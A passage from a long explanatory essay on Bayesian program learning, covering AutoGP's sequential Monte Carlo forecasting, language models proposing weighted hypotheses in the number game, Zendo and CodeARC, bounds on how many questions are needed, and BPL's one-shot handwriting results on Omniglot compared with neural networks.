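Coming first on five of the seven series is impressive for a method that had to find the form of each model itself. The paper calls the method "competitive" on the other two, which I think is too generous. On wheat, it came fifth out of six, with an error 50% larger than a straight line's.

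### Revising the programs as data arrive

The 2019 algorithm uses all the data at every step. If another month of passenger numbers comes in, it can't efficiently update the 60 programs. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is designed for such updates. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) presents AutoGP, a system that uses SMC to keep a set of weighted programs, called particles, and revise them with each new batch of data.

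Suppose AutoGP has four particles with equal weights and a new batch of data arrives. It first *reweights* them by Bayes' rule, using the old weights as the prior. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Program | Old weight | Probability of the new data | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Smooth | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Linear + periodic | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
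| Linear × periodic | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Two of the programs now have very little weight, but the computer would still spend half its time on them. So AutoGP *resamples* by drawing four new particles from the old ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. It might draw "linear × periodic" three times and "linear + periodic" once. It then makes the weights equal again, because the number of copies of each program now reflects its old weight.

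Three identical copies are no more useful than one, so the last step is to *rejuvenate* the particles. AutoGP applies MCMC moves like those in the 2019 paper to each copy, using all the data so far. One copy might get a slightly different cycle length, and another might gain a change point. This step produces new programs, since reweighting and resampling can only choose among existing ones.

An example in the 2023 paper shows how the programs change as data arrive. With very few observations, the forecasts spread widely. After a few more, a linear trend becomes prominent. Later, some particles combine a trend with a constant seasonal cycle, while others combine it with seasonal swings that grow. Further data resolve the split in favour of growing swings.

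SMC is also faster, even when all the data are available from the start. AutoGP can start with a small part of the data and double it at each stage. Since the computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, each stage needs an eighth as much as the next, and all the earlier stages together add about 14% to the computation of the last. By the last stage, the particles may already have roughly the right structure.

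Saad and colleagues compared SMC with MCMC and with greedy search, which starts with one basic pattern and keeps making whichever addition improves the fit most. Across eight series, MCMC usually reached similar accuracy to SMC but could take 10 to 100 times as long. Greedy search matched SMC on three series and did worse on five. On two of those five, its errors after 100 seconds were more than twice SMC's errors after one second.

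They then tested AutoGP on 1,428 monthly economic series from the M3 forecasting competition. It had the lowest overall error of the ten methods, with point forecasts more than 14% better and interval forecasts more than 6% better. On one of the two measures of point accuracy, its lead was statistically significant only for forecasts five or more months ahead. AutoGP took an average of about 35 seconds per series on a 48-thread server, compared with 21 seconds for AutoETS, a standard statistical method, and 37 seconds for an LSTM, a type of neural network.

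I'm cautious about the exact size of these gains because the researchers ran each method with ten random seeds and reported the lowest error. Someone making a real forecast can't pick the best seed this way, because they don't yet have the outcomes to compare against. Reporting the lowest error makes any method whose results vary from run to run, including AutoGP, look more accurate than it would be in practice.

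Other researchers have since adapted the method. *Incremental Structure Discovery of Classification via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends it from forecasting to sorting data into classes. *gallifrey* (Boettner, 2025) provides a version for astronomers, who can use it to separate the dip in a star's light caused by a passing planet from the star's own variation.

*Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) reports the most informative test of revision so far. Saad and Walker use an extension called Seasonal AutoGP to remove the usual yearly pattern from economic statistics, so that a normal December jump in sales doesn't look like growth. The system divides each program into its periodic and non-periodic parts and averages the results over all the particles. They compare it with X-13ARIMA-SEATS, which government agencies use for this.

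Seasonal AutoGP made smaller errors than X-13 on six of eight monthly US series when forecasting twelve months ahead. The largest improvements were 33% for core consumer prices and 24% for retail sales. The results for the COVID-19 recession are more interesting, because both systems had to estimate how much of a sudden collapse was seasonal.

X-13's largest revisions to its estimates for the month of the shock came 33 months later for retail sales and 37 months later for payroll employment and housing starts. Seasonal AutoGP made most of its revisions within two to five months. The two methods' seasonal patterns eventually agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.972.

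Seasonal AutoGP could also warn users that revisions were likely. It uses its particles to predict the data that might come next, then calculates how much each possible future would change today's estimate. In the month of the shock, this measure of risk was above its historical 95th percentile for four of the eight series, and three months later for all eight. X-13 has no comparable measure of future revisions. The ability to give this warning seems to me a better argument for keeping a weighted set of programs than the gains in accuracy, because a single best program can't show how much the alternatives' predictions differ.

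### Where the search breaks down

MCMC can get stuck when it must accept a worse program before it can reach a better one. Suppose the best program differs from the current one in two places, and making either change alone makes the data a million times less probable. The algorithm would accept the first change only about once in a million tries. It could make both changes at once by regrowing a larger part of the tree, but then the grammar would have to produce the right combination by luck. Ellis and colleagues point out that random searches over programs often get stuck this way, and Boettner notes the same problem with greedy search.

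A program with the right structure can still fit the data badly if its numbers are wrong. If a series has a 12-month cycle and the algorithm proposes adding a 9-month one, the new program may fit worse than a plain trend, and the algorithm will probably reject it. AutoGP therefore tries several sets of numbers for each new structure and favours those that fit well, with a correction so that it still targets the true posterior. In one example, five sets were enough for the algorithm to accept the change almost every time. AutoGP can also build a larger expression around an existing one, so it can turn "linear" into "linear + periodic" without losing the slope it has already learned. It still draws its proposals at random from a grammar, whereas many newer systems get theirs from language models.

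SMC can fail in a different way, with all its particles collapsing onto one hypothesis. In the number game, "powers of two" led "even numbers" by about 600 to 1 after 16, 8, 2 and 64. If a system with 60 particles resampled at those odds, it would have about a 90% chance of losing every copy of "even numbers". If the next number were 10, every remaining particle would give it a probability of zero, and the system would have nothing left to reweight. Exact inference would have switched to "even numbers".

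Allowing for noise prevents this complete failure, because 10 would then have a small probability under "powers of two" and rejuvenation could recreate "even numbers". Using more particles also helps, and AutoGP resamples only when the weights become very uneven. But if rejuvenation rarely finds the lost hypothesis again, the particles will be more alike than the data justify, making the system look much more certain than it should. Rejuvenation also takes more computation as data accumulate, because each move has to account for all the earlier observations. Saad and colleagues suggest that going beyond about 10,000 observations would require approximations that lose some accuracy.

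None of these methods can search outside the language that people gave them. AutoGP rewrites its models, but researchers fix the basic patterns, the operators, their probabilities and the rules for accepting changes. Building in more structure can help. In Saad and Walker's simulations of data similar to the airline series, X-13, which assumes a seasonal pattern from the start, recovered the seasonal part more accurately than seasonal AutoGP at intermediate levels of noise. Seasonal AutoGP did better mainly in the longest series, which gave it enough data to discover the pattern.

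The language can also determine the choice between models that data can't distinguish. Seasonal AutoGP treats "linear × periodic" as entirely seasonal before it applies a convention that removes the average level. Saad and Walker describe another model that assigns some of the same movement to a non-seasonal trend. The grammar can't express this model, so the system never evaluates it. More observations wouldn't help to choose between the two models, because both give every possible monthly series the same probability.

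## What changes when a language model proposes the programs?

AutoGP draws its proposals at random from a grammar, so it can spend a long time on programs whose output looks nothing like the data. A language model can base its proposals on the examples. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, it will probably propose "powers of two" within a few tries, because its training text contains many similar lists. It also writes in English or Python, so it can propose rules that a DSL's designers didn't think of.

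A language model often repeats itself, and many of the programs it suggests are wrong. Some systems therefore use it only as a proposal distribution. They run each program it suggests on the examples and use Bayes' rule to turn the results into weights. These systems keep a posterior, but it covers only the programs the language model has suggested.

### Weighing hypotheses written in English

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, tried this on the number game. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, suggested concepts in English, such as "square numbers", and translated each one into Python. The system ran each program on every number from 1 to 100 to find which numbers belonged to the concept, then calculated the likelihood using the size principle, with some allowance for noise. Tenenbaum's own model used 5,083 hypotheses. With 50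 to 100 suggestions, Ellis's system matched the ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants fairly well, and very closely once Ellis had tuned its prior on people's answers. The match was poor when the language model had to suggest concepts without seeing the examples.

Counting every suggestion would give too much weight to concepts that the language model suggests often. If it suggested "even numbers" ten times as often as "powers of two", "even numbers" would get ten times the credit for that reason alone. The standard correction divides each suggestion's prior times likelihood by the probability that the model would suggest it. OpenAI didn't reveal that probability for GPT-4, so Ellis took a simpler approach, removing duplicates and weighting each distinct concept by its prior times its likelihood.

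Ellis also tested his system on 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, comparing it with one that searched a DSL by MCMC. The DSL had 28 building blocks chosen for this dataset, and its search made about a billion proposals in total. The language model made only 100 proposals per batch of examples, yet Ellis's system matched people's answers somewhat better. He then invented two concepts that the DSL couldn't express, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen people learned both quickly, and so did his system.

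Others soon extended the method. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) combined it with sequential Monte Carlo and used the weighted hypotheses to choose experiments. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used it to infer Python programs that predict what another agent will do. In 2026, Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the method with people on several kinds of task, and Chan and Cotterell worked out how many questions the method needs.

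### Revising the hypotheses

Piriyakulkij and colleagues use the algorithm LLM-SMC-S, which first appeared in the 2024 paper. Each particle is a hypothesis made up of an English description and a Python function that implements it. When a new example arrives, the system gives the language model the current hypotheses and all the examples so far, and prompts it for new or revised hypotheses. The system then runs the code of every hypothesis, old and new, on all the examples, and reweights and resamples the hypotheses much as AutoGP does.

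The language model's suggestions replace AutoGP's random changes. In the 2024 version, the language model revises only the hypotheses that fit worst, so the system doesn't waste compute on those that already work.

The prior depends on the description. In the number game, each extra word makes a hypothesis less plausible by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. "Powers of two except 32" has two more words than "powers of two", so it starts out about 7.4 times less plausible. This penalty is mild compared with that of a DSL that can't express exceptions, which would rule the hypothesis out.

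*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* proves that if the weighted particles correctly represent the old posterior on average before an update, they correctly represent the new one on average afterward. To calculate the weights, the system has to divide by the probability of each proposal. The 2026 version avoids having to work out this probability by pooling the old hypotheses with the new suggestions and treating everything in the pool as equally likely to be proposed. However, a hypothesis outside the pool can't be selected at that step, and the proof's guarantee doesn't cover it.

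The largest test used 250 problems that Joshua Rule and colleagues had given to people. In each problem, the learner sees a series of examples in which a hidden procedure turns one list into another, and has to work out the procedure. Rule's team had built a programming language for these problems and searched up to 500,000 programs after each example. With only five proposals, LLM-SMC-S was far better than that search at predicting which problems people would find easy or hard. On 70 of the 100 easier problems, it also matched people's example-by-example progress most closely.

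The contrast between five and 500,000 is striking, but it compares only the number of proposals, and a suggestion from GPT-4, the main model in these experiments, takes far more computation than testing a short program. Rule's team had tested its system on only the 100 easier problems, while these experiments also ran it on the other 150. The main result measures resemblance to people, who get many of these problems wrong.

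In the number game, a model had to reason imperfectly to resemble people. Piriyakulkij and colleagues modelled an experiment in which people saw the same seven numbers in two orders. After seeing 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, people favoured numbers around 30. When 31 came second to last, they settled on multiples of three and ignored 31. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same answer for both orders, because multiplying likelihoods in a different order doesn't change the product.

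With 70 particles, LLM-SMC-S reproduced people's tendency to stick to their first idea. People who had to memorise three other numbers during the task stuck to it more strongly, and cutting the system to 20 particles had a similar effect. This is a success for psychology but a problem for someone using the system to tidy a spreadsheet, because the result can depend on which name they corrected first.

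### Choosing the next question

A system with several weighted hypotheses can also work out which example would be most useful to see next. In the spreadsheet example, three rules remained after "Turing" and "Hopper". Suppose the system can ask the user about one more name.

| Name | Keep the last word (0.5) | Keep the second word (0.375) | Keep the last six characters (0.125) | Expected information gain |
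|---|---|---|---|---|
| John von Neumann | Neumann | von | eumann | 1.41 bits |
| Ada Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace | velace | 0.54 bits |

An answer with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The expected information gain is the average across the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For "John von Neumann", it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.375 × 1.42 + 0.125 × 3, or about 1.41 bits. For "Ada Lovelace", two of the rules give the same answer, so it is 0.875 × 0.19 + 0.125 × 3, or about 0.54 bits. The system should ask about John von Neumann, because any of the three answers would leave only one possible rule.

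This short calculation works because each rule predicts exactly one answer. With noisy rules, the system has to compare the whole posterior before and after each possible answer. In both cases it needs at least two hypotheses, because with only one, the expected gain is zero for every question and the system can't use it to choose which to ask.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* tests this on a version of Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. The player sees one arrangement that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns whether each follows it. The player then judges eight test arrangements, of which guessing would get about four right.

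| Player | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| People | 5.26 |
| Language model playing on its own | 4.60 |
| LLM-SMC-S, language model chooses the experiments | 4.72 |
| LLM-SMC-S, random experiments | 5.84 |
| LLM-SMC-S, highest expected information gain | 6.55 |

The language model was good at suggesting rules but worse than chance at choosing experiments. When the system picked the most informative of ten candidate experiments, it scored 6.55 whether the candidates came from the language model or from a simple random generator.

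The most accurate version treated every rule as strict, but it was a poor model of people, explaining 10% of the variation in human accuracy across rules and types of test arrangement. When the model allowed rules that hold only most of the time, it explained 57%, and its score fell to 5.35, close to the human average.

### How many questions are enough?

Chan and Cotterell put a limit on the number of questions. Their system stops when one group of programs, all of which agree on a fixed set of test inputs, has more than half the posterior probability. If the right group starts with no more than half the probability and every answer is sure to carry at least γ (gamma) bits, then:

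questions ≤ ⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1 / (2 × prior of the right group))⌋ + 1

The half-brackets mean "round down". With a prior of 2^−20 and 2 bits per answer, the limit is ⌊19/2⌋ + 1 = 10.

If an answer is sure to carry 2 bits, then even the most probable answer had a probability of no more than 1/4 beforehand. The right group always predicts the answer correctly, so Bayes' rule divides the group's probability by the answer's, making it at least four times as large. Nine answers raise it from 2^−20 to at least 1/4, and a tenth must take it past one half if it isn't there already.

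Two bits per answer is hard to guarantee, because the surviving programs would have to split across at least four different outputs every time. A yes-or-no question can never guarantee more than one bit. Our question about John von Neumann guarantees exactly one bit, because its most probable answer has a probability of one half. In the experiments, the most informative questions guaranteed between 0.70 and 0.99 bits on average, depending on the language model. If every answer guaranteed 0.7 bits, the limit for the same prior would be 28 questions.

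The limit applies however the system chooses its questions from the test inputs, so it isn't evidence that information gain is the best way to choose them. It also covers only when the system will stop, and as we saw earlier, the system can still choose a wrong group with a higher prior.

### The CodeARC results

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. For each function, a language model sees a few inputs with their outputs and has to write a program that behaves the same way as the function. It can see at most 30 examples in total. In the original set-up, the model chooses more inputs to try and can twice submit a program to a tester, which looks for inputs where the program's output differs from the function's.

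Chan and Cotterell compared this set-up with their own method on six language models. Their method samples 64 programs and weights them. It then requests the correct output for the most informative of 64 test inputs, drops the programs that get it wrong, and samples again when too few are left. It submits only one program. The table shows the results when both methods start with a single example.

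| Language model | Correct, model alone | Correct, Bayesian method | Examples seen, model alone | Examples seen, Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

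The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 22 percentage points with up to 10.5 fewer examples, but the two figures come from different models. Olmo gained 22 points when it started with ten examples, while the reduction of 10.5 examples was for Qwen2.5 7B when it started with one. Ministral became less accurate. The typical gain with one starting example was about eight points, which is still substantial for models that were getting only 13% to 25% right.

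Much of the improvement probably comes from sampling many programs. Chan and Cotterell also tested a version that asked no questions. It drew 112 programs, discarded those that didn't fit the single starting example, and returned one from the largest remaining group. For Olmo, this raised accuracy from 6% to 16%, and the full method, which asks questions, reached 24%. Choosing the full method's questions at random changed accuracy little and required only about one more example per problem. Asking questions clearly helped, but finding the best question mattered much less than it did in Zendo.

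The method makes 32 to 78 calls to the language model per problem, compared with 5 to 10 for the model alone. It also had a small advantage, because the language model that wrote the test inputs was given ten examples of each function, even in the runs that were meant to start with one. Rebuilding the inputs from the single visible example changed accuracy by two points or less for five of the models, but it lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy from 34% to 28%.

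A better language model working alone can outperform the Bayesian method. Wei and colleagues had already reported 52.7% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, given ten examples. The Bayesian method's best result, also from ten examples, was 41.5%.

### When the language model gets it wrong

Of Chan and Cotterell's runs that started from one example, 13% to 49%, depending on the model, ended without a program that fitted all the answers. Another 34% to 63% ended with a wrong program.

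The second group is more worrying, because those runs looked successful. If the prior were accurate and the system calculated the posterior exactly, a program from a group with more than half the probability would belong to the right group more than half the time. Of the runs that passed this threshold, only about 28% for Olmo and 48% for Qwen2.5 32B produced a correct program. These figures don't test the prior alone, since the system works from a small sample and the tester searches for inputs where the program fails. But the language models' priors were overconfident, as we saw earlier, so a wrong program that the prior favoured needed only a little support to pass the threshold.

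The language model may also fail to propose the right program. If it proposes that program once in 100 tries on average, a sample of 64 programs will miss it 53% of the time, and a sample of 256 will miss it 8% of the time. In the experiments, accuracy was still rising at 256 programs, which suggests that many failures happened this way. Changing the weights on the sampled programs cannot help when the right one is not among them, but new answers can prompt the model to suggest better programs.

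Stronger models may need fewer hypotheses. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a children's puzzle with five locked boxes and 13 keys. A misleading hint suggests matching keys to boxes by colour, but each box opens with the key whose number equals the number of shapes on the box. Of 100 children aged 7 to 10, 66% opened all the boxes, but only 15% showed afterwards that they had learned the rule. DeepSeek V3.2 kept ten hypotheses and never found the rule, even with a full description of every box. GPT-5.2 could finish the puzzle with one hypothesis, which it revised as it went.

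Strong models may still need a weighted set of hypotheses. In the same study, language models that kept no explicit hypotheses opened every box in fewer than 15 attempts when the keys worked reliably, so finishing the puzzle doesn't require learning the rule. The user also can't tell from a single hypothesis whether another rule fits equally well.

This method is hardest to use with the best models, because Chan and Cotterell's weights require the exact probability of a program under two different prompts, and companies that sell access to their models often keep these probabilities private. Chan and Cotterell studied six small, downloadable models, so we don't know whether the strongest current models are as overconfident about programs.

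### Has the model seen the answers before?

The CodeARC functions come from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three public collections of programming problems from 2021, so their solutions could easily be in a language model's training text. Wei and colleagues removed the written descriptions and, in one version, replaced every function's name with "solution". Without the names, o3-mini's score fell from 59.5% to 52.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 11.0% to 4.8%.

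This doesn't measure memorisation, because a name like "is_palindrome" would help even a model that had never seen the benchmark. The low scores suggest that the models weren't just reciting answers, although a model could have memorised a function without being able to recognise it from its outputs. Memorisation would help both methods in Chan and Cotterell's comparison, but perhaps not equally, because a system that samples about 110 programs has more chances to produce one it has seen before.

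The number game has the same problem, since textbooks describe it and those descriptions may be in a language model's training data. Ellis's "majority colour" experiment is better evidence, because he made up the concepts and collected new human answers. The 2024 Zendo study added the rule "the majority of blocks is red", which an earlier DSL designed for Zendo couldn't express. People and LLM-SMC-S both learned it 30% to 40% of the time. These results make it unlikely that the systems depend on remembering particular tasks, though the ideas of a majority and a colour are common in training data.

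### Do "few examples" still mean much?

One view is that a system like this doesn't really learn from few examples, because the language model was trained on a large part of the internet and the examples only help to pick out something it learned in training. If training raises the right group's prior from 2^−20 to 2^−4, then at 2 bits per answer the limit on questions falls from ten to two. The system starts closer to the right program because of text that other people wrote, but it is no better at learning from each answer. If we count that text as data, this is among the methods that use the most data.

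The other answer is that the model's training doesn't matter to the person with the spreadsheet. Once the model is trained, millions of people can use it without repeating that training. For each new task, a user corrects two or three names. People playing the number game also rely on years of school arithmetic, and nobody counts those years along with their four examples.

Both answers are right, but they support different claims. Needing few examples is good evidence that a system will save its users work, but weak evidence that it can learn something unfamiliar. Piriyakulkij and colleagues concede that their approach "cannot learn what pretrained models do not already understand". "Majority colour" was new to the experiment, but anyone who reads English already knows the ideas it combines. A fair test of learning something unfamiliar would need rules built from ideas that are rare or absent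 in the training text.

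## Does it need fewer examples than deep learning?

The best-known evidence that program learning needs fewer examples than deep learning comes from a test on handwriting. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) tested BPL on Omniglot, a new dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and a few invented for television. Omniglot has 20 drawings of each character, each with a recording of how the pen moved.

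In the main test, the learner sees one drawing of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, all from the same alphabet. It then has to identify a new drawing of one of them. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. BPL was wrong 3.3% of the time, people 4.5%, and the best neural network at the time 8.0%. Networks have improved a great deal since then, but the test still illustrates what the phrase "one example" leaves out.

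### How BPL draws a character

A BPL program is a set of instructions for drawing. BPL invents a new character like this:

1. Choose the number of strokes. A stroke starts when the pen touches the paper and ends when it lifts.
2. Build each stroke from short movements, chosen from a library of 1,250. The probability of each movement depends on the one before it.
3. Choose where each stroke begins. The chances are 50% for a point along an earlier stroke, 11% for the end of one, 5% for the start of one, and 34% for a position unrelated to the others.
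4. Draw the character, with some random wobble, resizing and shifting, and lay down ink along the path.

The first three steps define the character, and repeating the fourth gives another drawing of it.

To recognise a character, BPL works backwards from the image. It thins the lines to a single pixel, traces many routes the pen might have taken, and scores each route by its prior and likelihood. It keeps a short weighted list of the best programs, which approximates a posterior, though only over the programs its search has found. When a new drawing arrives, BPL adjusts the wobble, size and position in each program to fit the drawing as well as possible. It then chooses the character whose programs make the new drawing most probable.

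The researchers wrote the four kinds of starting point, the mathematics of the curves and the model of how ink spreads. BPL learned its library of movements and most of its probabilities from 30 background alphabets, which contain 964 characters and don't appear in the test. There were 20 drawings of each character, so BPL had learned from about 19,000 drawings before it was given one example of a new character.

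### The 2015 results

Lake and colleagues also retrained BPL on two smaller sets of five alphabets each, which is closer to the number most people have experience with. They then removed parts of the model to see which mattered.

| Learner | Errors, 30 background alphabets | Errors, 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% | – |
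| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| BPL without its learned knowledge of how drawings vary | 11.0% | – |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% | – |

A convolutional network checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. A Siamese network runs two images through identical copies of a network and predicts whether the images match.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Each model was tested on 400 drawings, so the gap between 3.3% and 4.5% is about five drawings. The people also answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. The more interesting result is in the right-hand column, where removing 25 alphabets raised BPL's error rate by about one percentage point and the convolutional network's by about ten. BPL has built-in assumptions that characters consist of strokes that join in certain ways, whereas the network had to learn what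 it could from the pictures.

The last two rows suggest that BPL needed both its built-in structure and its background data. With either one removed, it did at best slightly better than an ordinary network trained on 30 alphabets.

Recognition was one of five tasks. For the other four, Lake and colleagues showed judges the work of people and of BPL side by side and asked which came from the machine. A score of 50% means the judges couldn't tell which was which.

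- For new drawings of an unfamiliar character, the judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance.
- For new characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, they were right 49% of the time.
- For new characters with no such constraint, they were right 51% of the time.
- For films of a character being drawn, which test whether BPL splits it into sensible strokes, they were right 59% of the time.

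Judges identified BPL's new drawings as machine-made 80% of the time when the model lacked its learned knowledge of how drawings vary, and 65% of the time when it was limited to one stroke per character.

In the third result, BPL reached 51% by reusing whole strokes from the background characters. When it drew characters straight from its prior, the judges were right more often, 57% of the time. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, trace this weakness to BPL's assumption that the strokes in a character are largely independent of each other, whereas real characters have more structure.

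### What neural networks have done since

Omniglot became popular with neural network researchers, but many made the task easier. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed three years of results in *The Omniglot challenge* and found that researchers often took the 20 characters from different alphabets, which look less alike than characters from the same alphabet. Many also trained on 40 alphabets and rotated each character in 90-degree steps to get four times as many characters.

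A prototypical network, which learns to place images of the same character close together, had an error rate of 4.0% on this easier version and 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it on the original version. With five background alphabets, its error rate averaged 30%, compared with about 4% for BPL. One network reached 1.5% on characters from a single alphabet, but it also trained on the rotated characters and on distorted images.

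In 2021, a network finally beat BPL with the same 30 alphabets and no extra images. Its error rate was 2.5%. The network, described in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021), used attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate different parts of its input to each other. It first relates the parts within each image, then compares the parts of one image with those of the other.

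Polis and Ilin report a perfect score in their abstract, but it comes from a version of the test in which the network matches all 20 drawings at once, using the fact that each shows a different character. This is much easier, because 19 correct matches determine the last one. The 2.5% figure is the fair one to compare with BPL's 3.3%, and again the gap is only about three drawings in 400.

BPL had pen recordings to learn from, while the networks had only pictures. The recordings probably helped BPL learn from little data because it also had a model of drawing that could use them. They don't help much by themselves. When Polis and Ilin trained a version of their network on points along the pen's path instead of images, its error rate rose to 14.5%. Polis and Ilin think the image version does better because its convolutional layers recognise a shape wherever it appears.

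Progress on the other four tasks is harder to measure. Feinman and Lake kept BPL's outline, in which a program draws one stroke after another, but replaced its hand-designed probabilities with neural networks that determine where to start, what to draw and when to stop. A single model recognized characters with an error rate of 5.7%, split them into strokes, produced new drawings of them and invented new characters. They compared its drawings with people's only by eye.

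Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, tried to do without background alphabets altogether. Their system describes a character as about ten overlapping blobs of ink and recognises a new drawing by how well the blobs overlap. It got 29% of the original recognition test wrong, so background data clearly matters there. Yet when a small network learned from variations on those blobs, 20 judges could pick out its drawings only 52% of the time across the three drawing tasks. (The researchers did use some other characters to tune two settings.)

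Diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, have improved too. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that, when given a single example, they drew more like people than earlier networks, but a gap remained. *Latent Representation Matters* (Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues, 2024) called the gap "almost closed" after adding training objectives that encourage the network to organise its drawings by category and avoid storing the same information twice.

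None of these systems does all five of the tasks that BPL did in 2015. This favours learning a program, because the same instructions for drawing a character can be used to recognise it, redraw it and split it into strokes. It doesn't prove that networks can't do the same, since most of the people building them weren't trying to.

### How a network learns to learn

Many of the networks in the 2019 review became good at learning from one example through meta-learning, in which a network is trained on the test task itself rather than on learning 964 characters. Each training round picks some characters at random, shows the network one drawing of each, and asks it to identify new drawings of them. The next round uses different characters, so memorising the previous set doesn't help. After tens of thousands of rounds, the network is good at telling new characters apart.

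Under the right conditions, a network trained this way makes Bayesian predictions. Suppose it trains on nine million rounds of the number game. The hidden rule is "even numbers" in eight million of them and "powers of two" in the other million, which gives the same 8 to 1 starting odds as before.

About one in 2,500 even-number rounds begins with 16 and then 8, which makes about 3,200 rounds. About one in 36 powers-of-two rounds begins the same way, which makes about 27,800. Nothing in the network's input distinguishes the two kinds of round. Training penalises the network for giving the right answer a low probability, and the average penalty is smallest when its probabilities match how often each answer turns out to be right. The number 10 fits the rule in 3,200 of these 31,000 rounds, so the best possible network gives 10 about a 10% probability of fitting.

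This matches the odds of 8.7 to 1 that Bayes' rule gave earlier, but the network never has to list the rules or calculate a posterior over them. *TabMosaic* (2026) makes the general point that a network trained well enough on data from many hidden tasks will average over the tasks without explicitly identifying the current one.

This is also one way to understand in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as amortised inference, meaning that the network learns a computationally demanding calculation once, during training, and can then reuse it with little computation. AutoGP, by contrast, has to search for programs again for every new series.

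The same idea suggests writing down a Bayesian prior, using it to generate millions of small datasets, and training a network to predict their missing values. The result is called a *prior-data fitted network*. According to *TabMosaic*, such a network can approximate the posterior prediction for a missing cell in a table it has never seen. Researchers don't have to collect the training data, but they still have to choose the prior that generates it.

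All this describes the best possible network, and real ones may fall short. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who trained networks on problems where long MCMC runs could closely approximate the true posterior. The networks often came close to it, and often stayed close when the test data differed from the training data.

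*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary language, so when a network's answers look Bayesian, researchers can't tell whether it is doing Bayesian calculation or using rules of thumb or memorised templates. The paper instead tests networks on tasks with a known posterior and far too many possible cases to memorise. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes another strict test, which compares the network's loss after every token with that of the exact Bayesian prediction.

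The practice rounds also play the same role as the DSL in program synthesis. If every round of the number game used one of the two rules, a learner shown 3, 9 and 15 would face a case unlike any it had practised. Exact inference would show that no rule in the prior could explain the data. But the network would still give an answer, and the argument above places no limit on how bad it could be.

Some of what a network learns can still carry over to very different data. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a network to match and copy random numbers, then froze everything except the input and output layers. It retrained only those layers on Omniglot, and the network learned to use examples in its input to tell five characters apart.

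### Checking a rule against the examples

Networks used to do badly at combining new rules, and one experiment shows how much a program can help. In an earlier study, people had learned a tiny artificial language from 14 examples and then had to carry out ten new instructions. Each instruction stood for a row of coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one, and "kiki" means "swap what comes before and after", then "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one.

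Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network on random languages of this kind. It learned to write out the full set of rules from some examples. In the test, the system runs the rules on every example. If any answer is wrong, the network writes another set, and this repeats for up to 30 seconds.

| Method | Correct on the new instructions |
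|---|---|
| Network proposes rules, system checks them | 98.75% |
| Network proposes rules, system uses the first set | 37.5% |
| Meta-learned network answers directly | 25% |

The first two rows use the same network, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from checking. A network that answers directly produces nothing that can be run on the examples, so it can't detect its mistakes this way. Only the version with checking stayed accurate on languages with more rules than any in training. That version isn't fully Bayesian, though, because it stops at the first set of rules that fits and assigns no weights to candidate rule sets.

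The 25% is not a permanent limit on networks. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a constantly changing stream of tasks that require combining familiar parts in new ways. They report that it could generalise as systematically as people. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* describes a similar result on a simpler problem, where a network correctly handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

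Lake helped design BPL and worked on the 2020 and 2023 systems. In the 2023 work he moved knowledge about combining parts out of the model and into the practice tasks, but somebody still has to design tasks that reward the right kind of generalisation.

### The ARC puzzles

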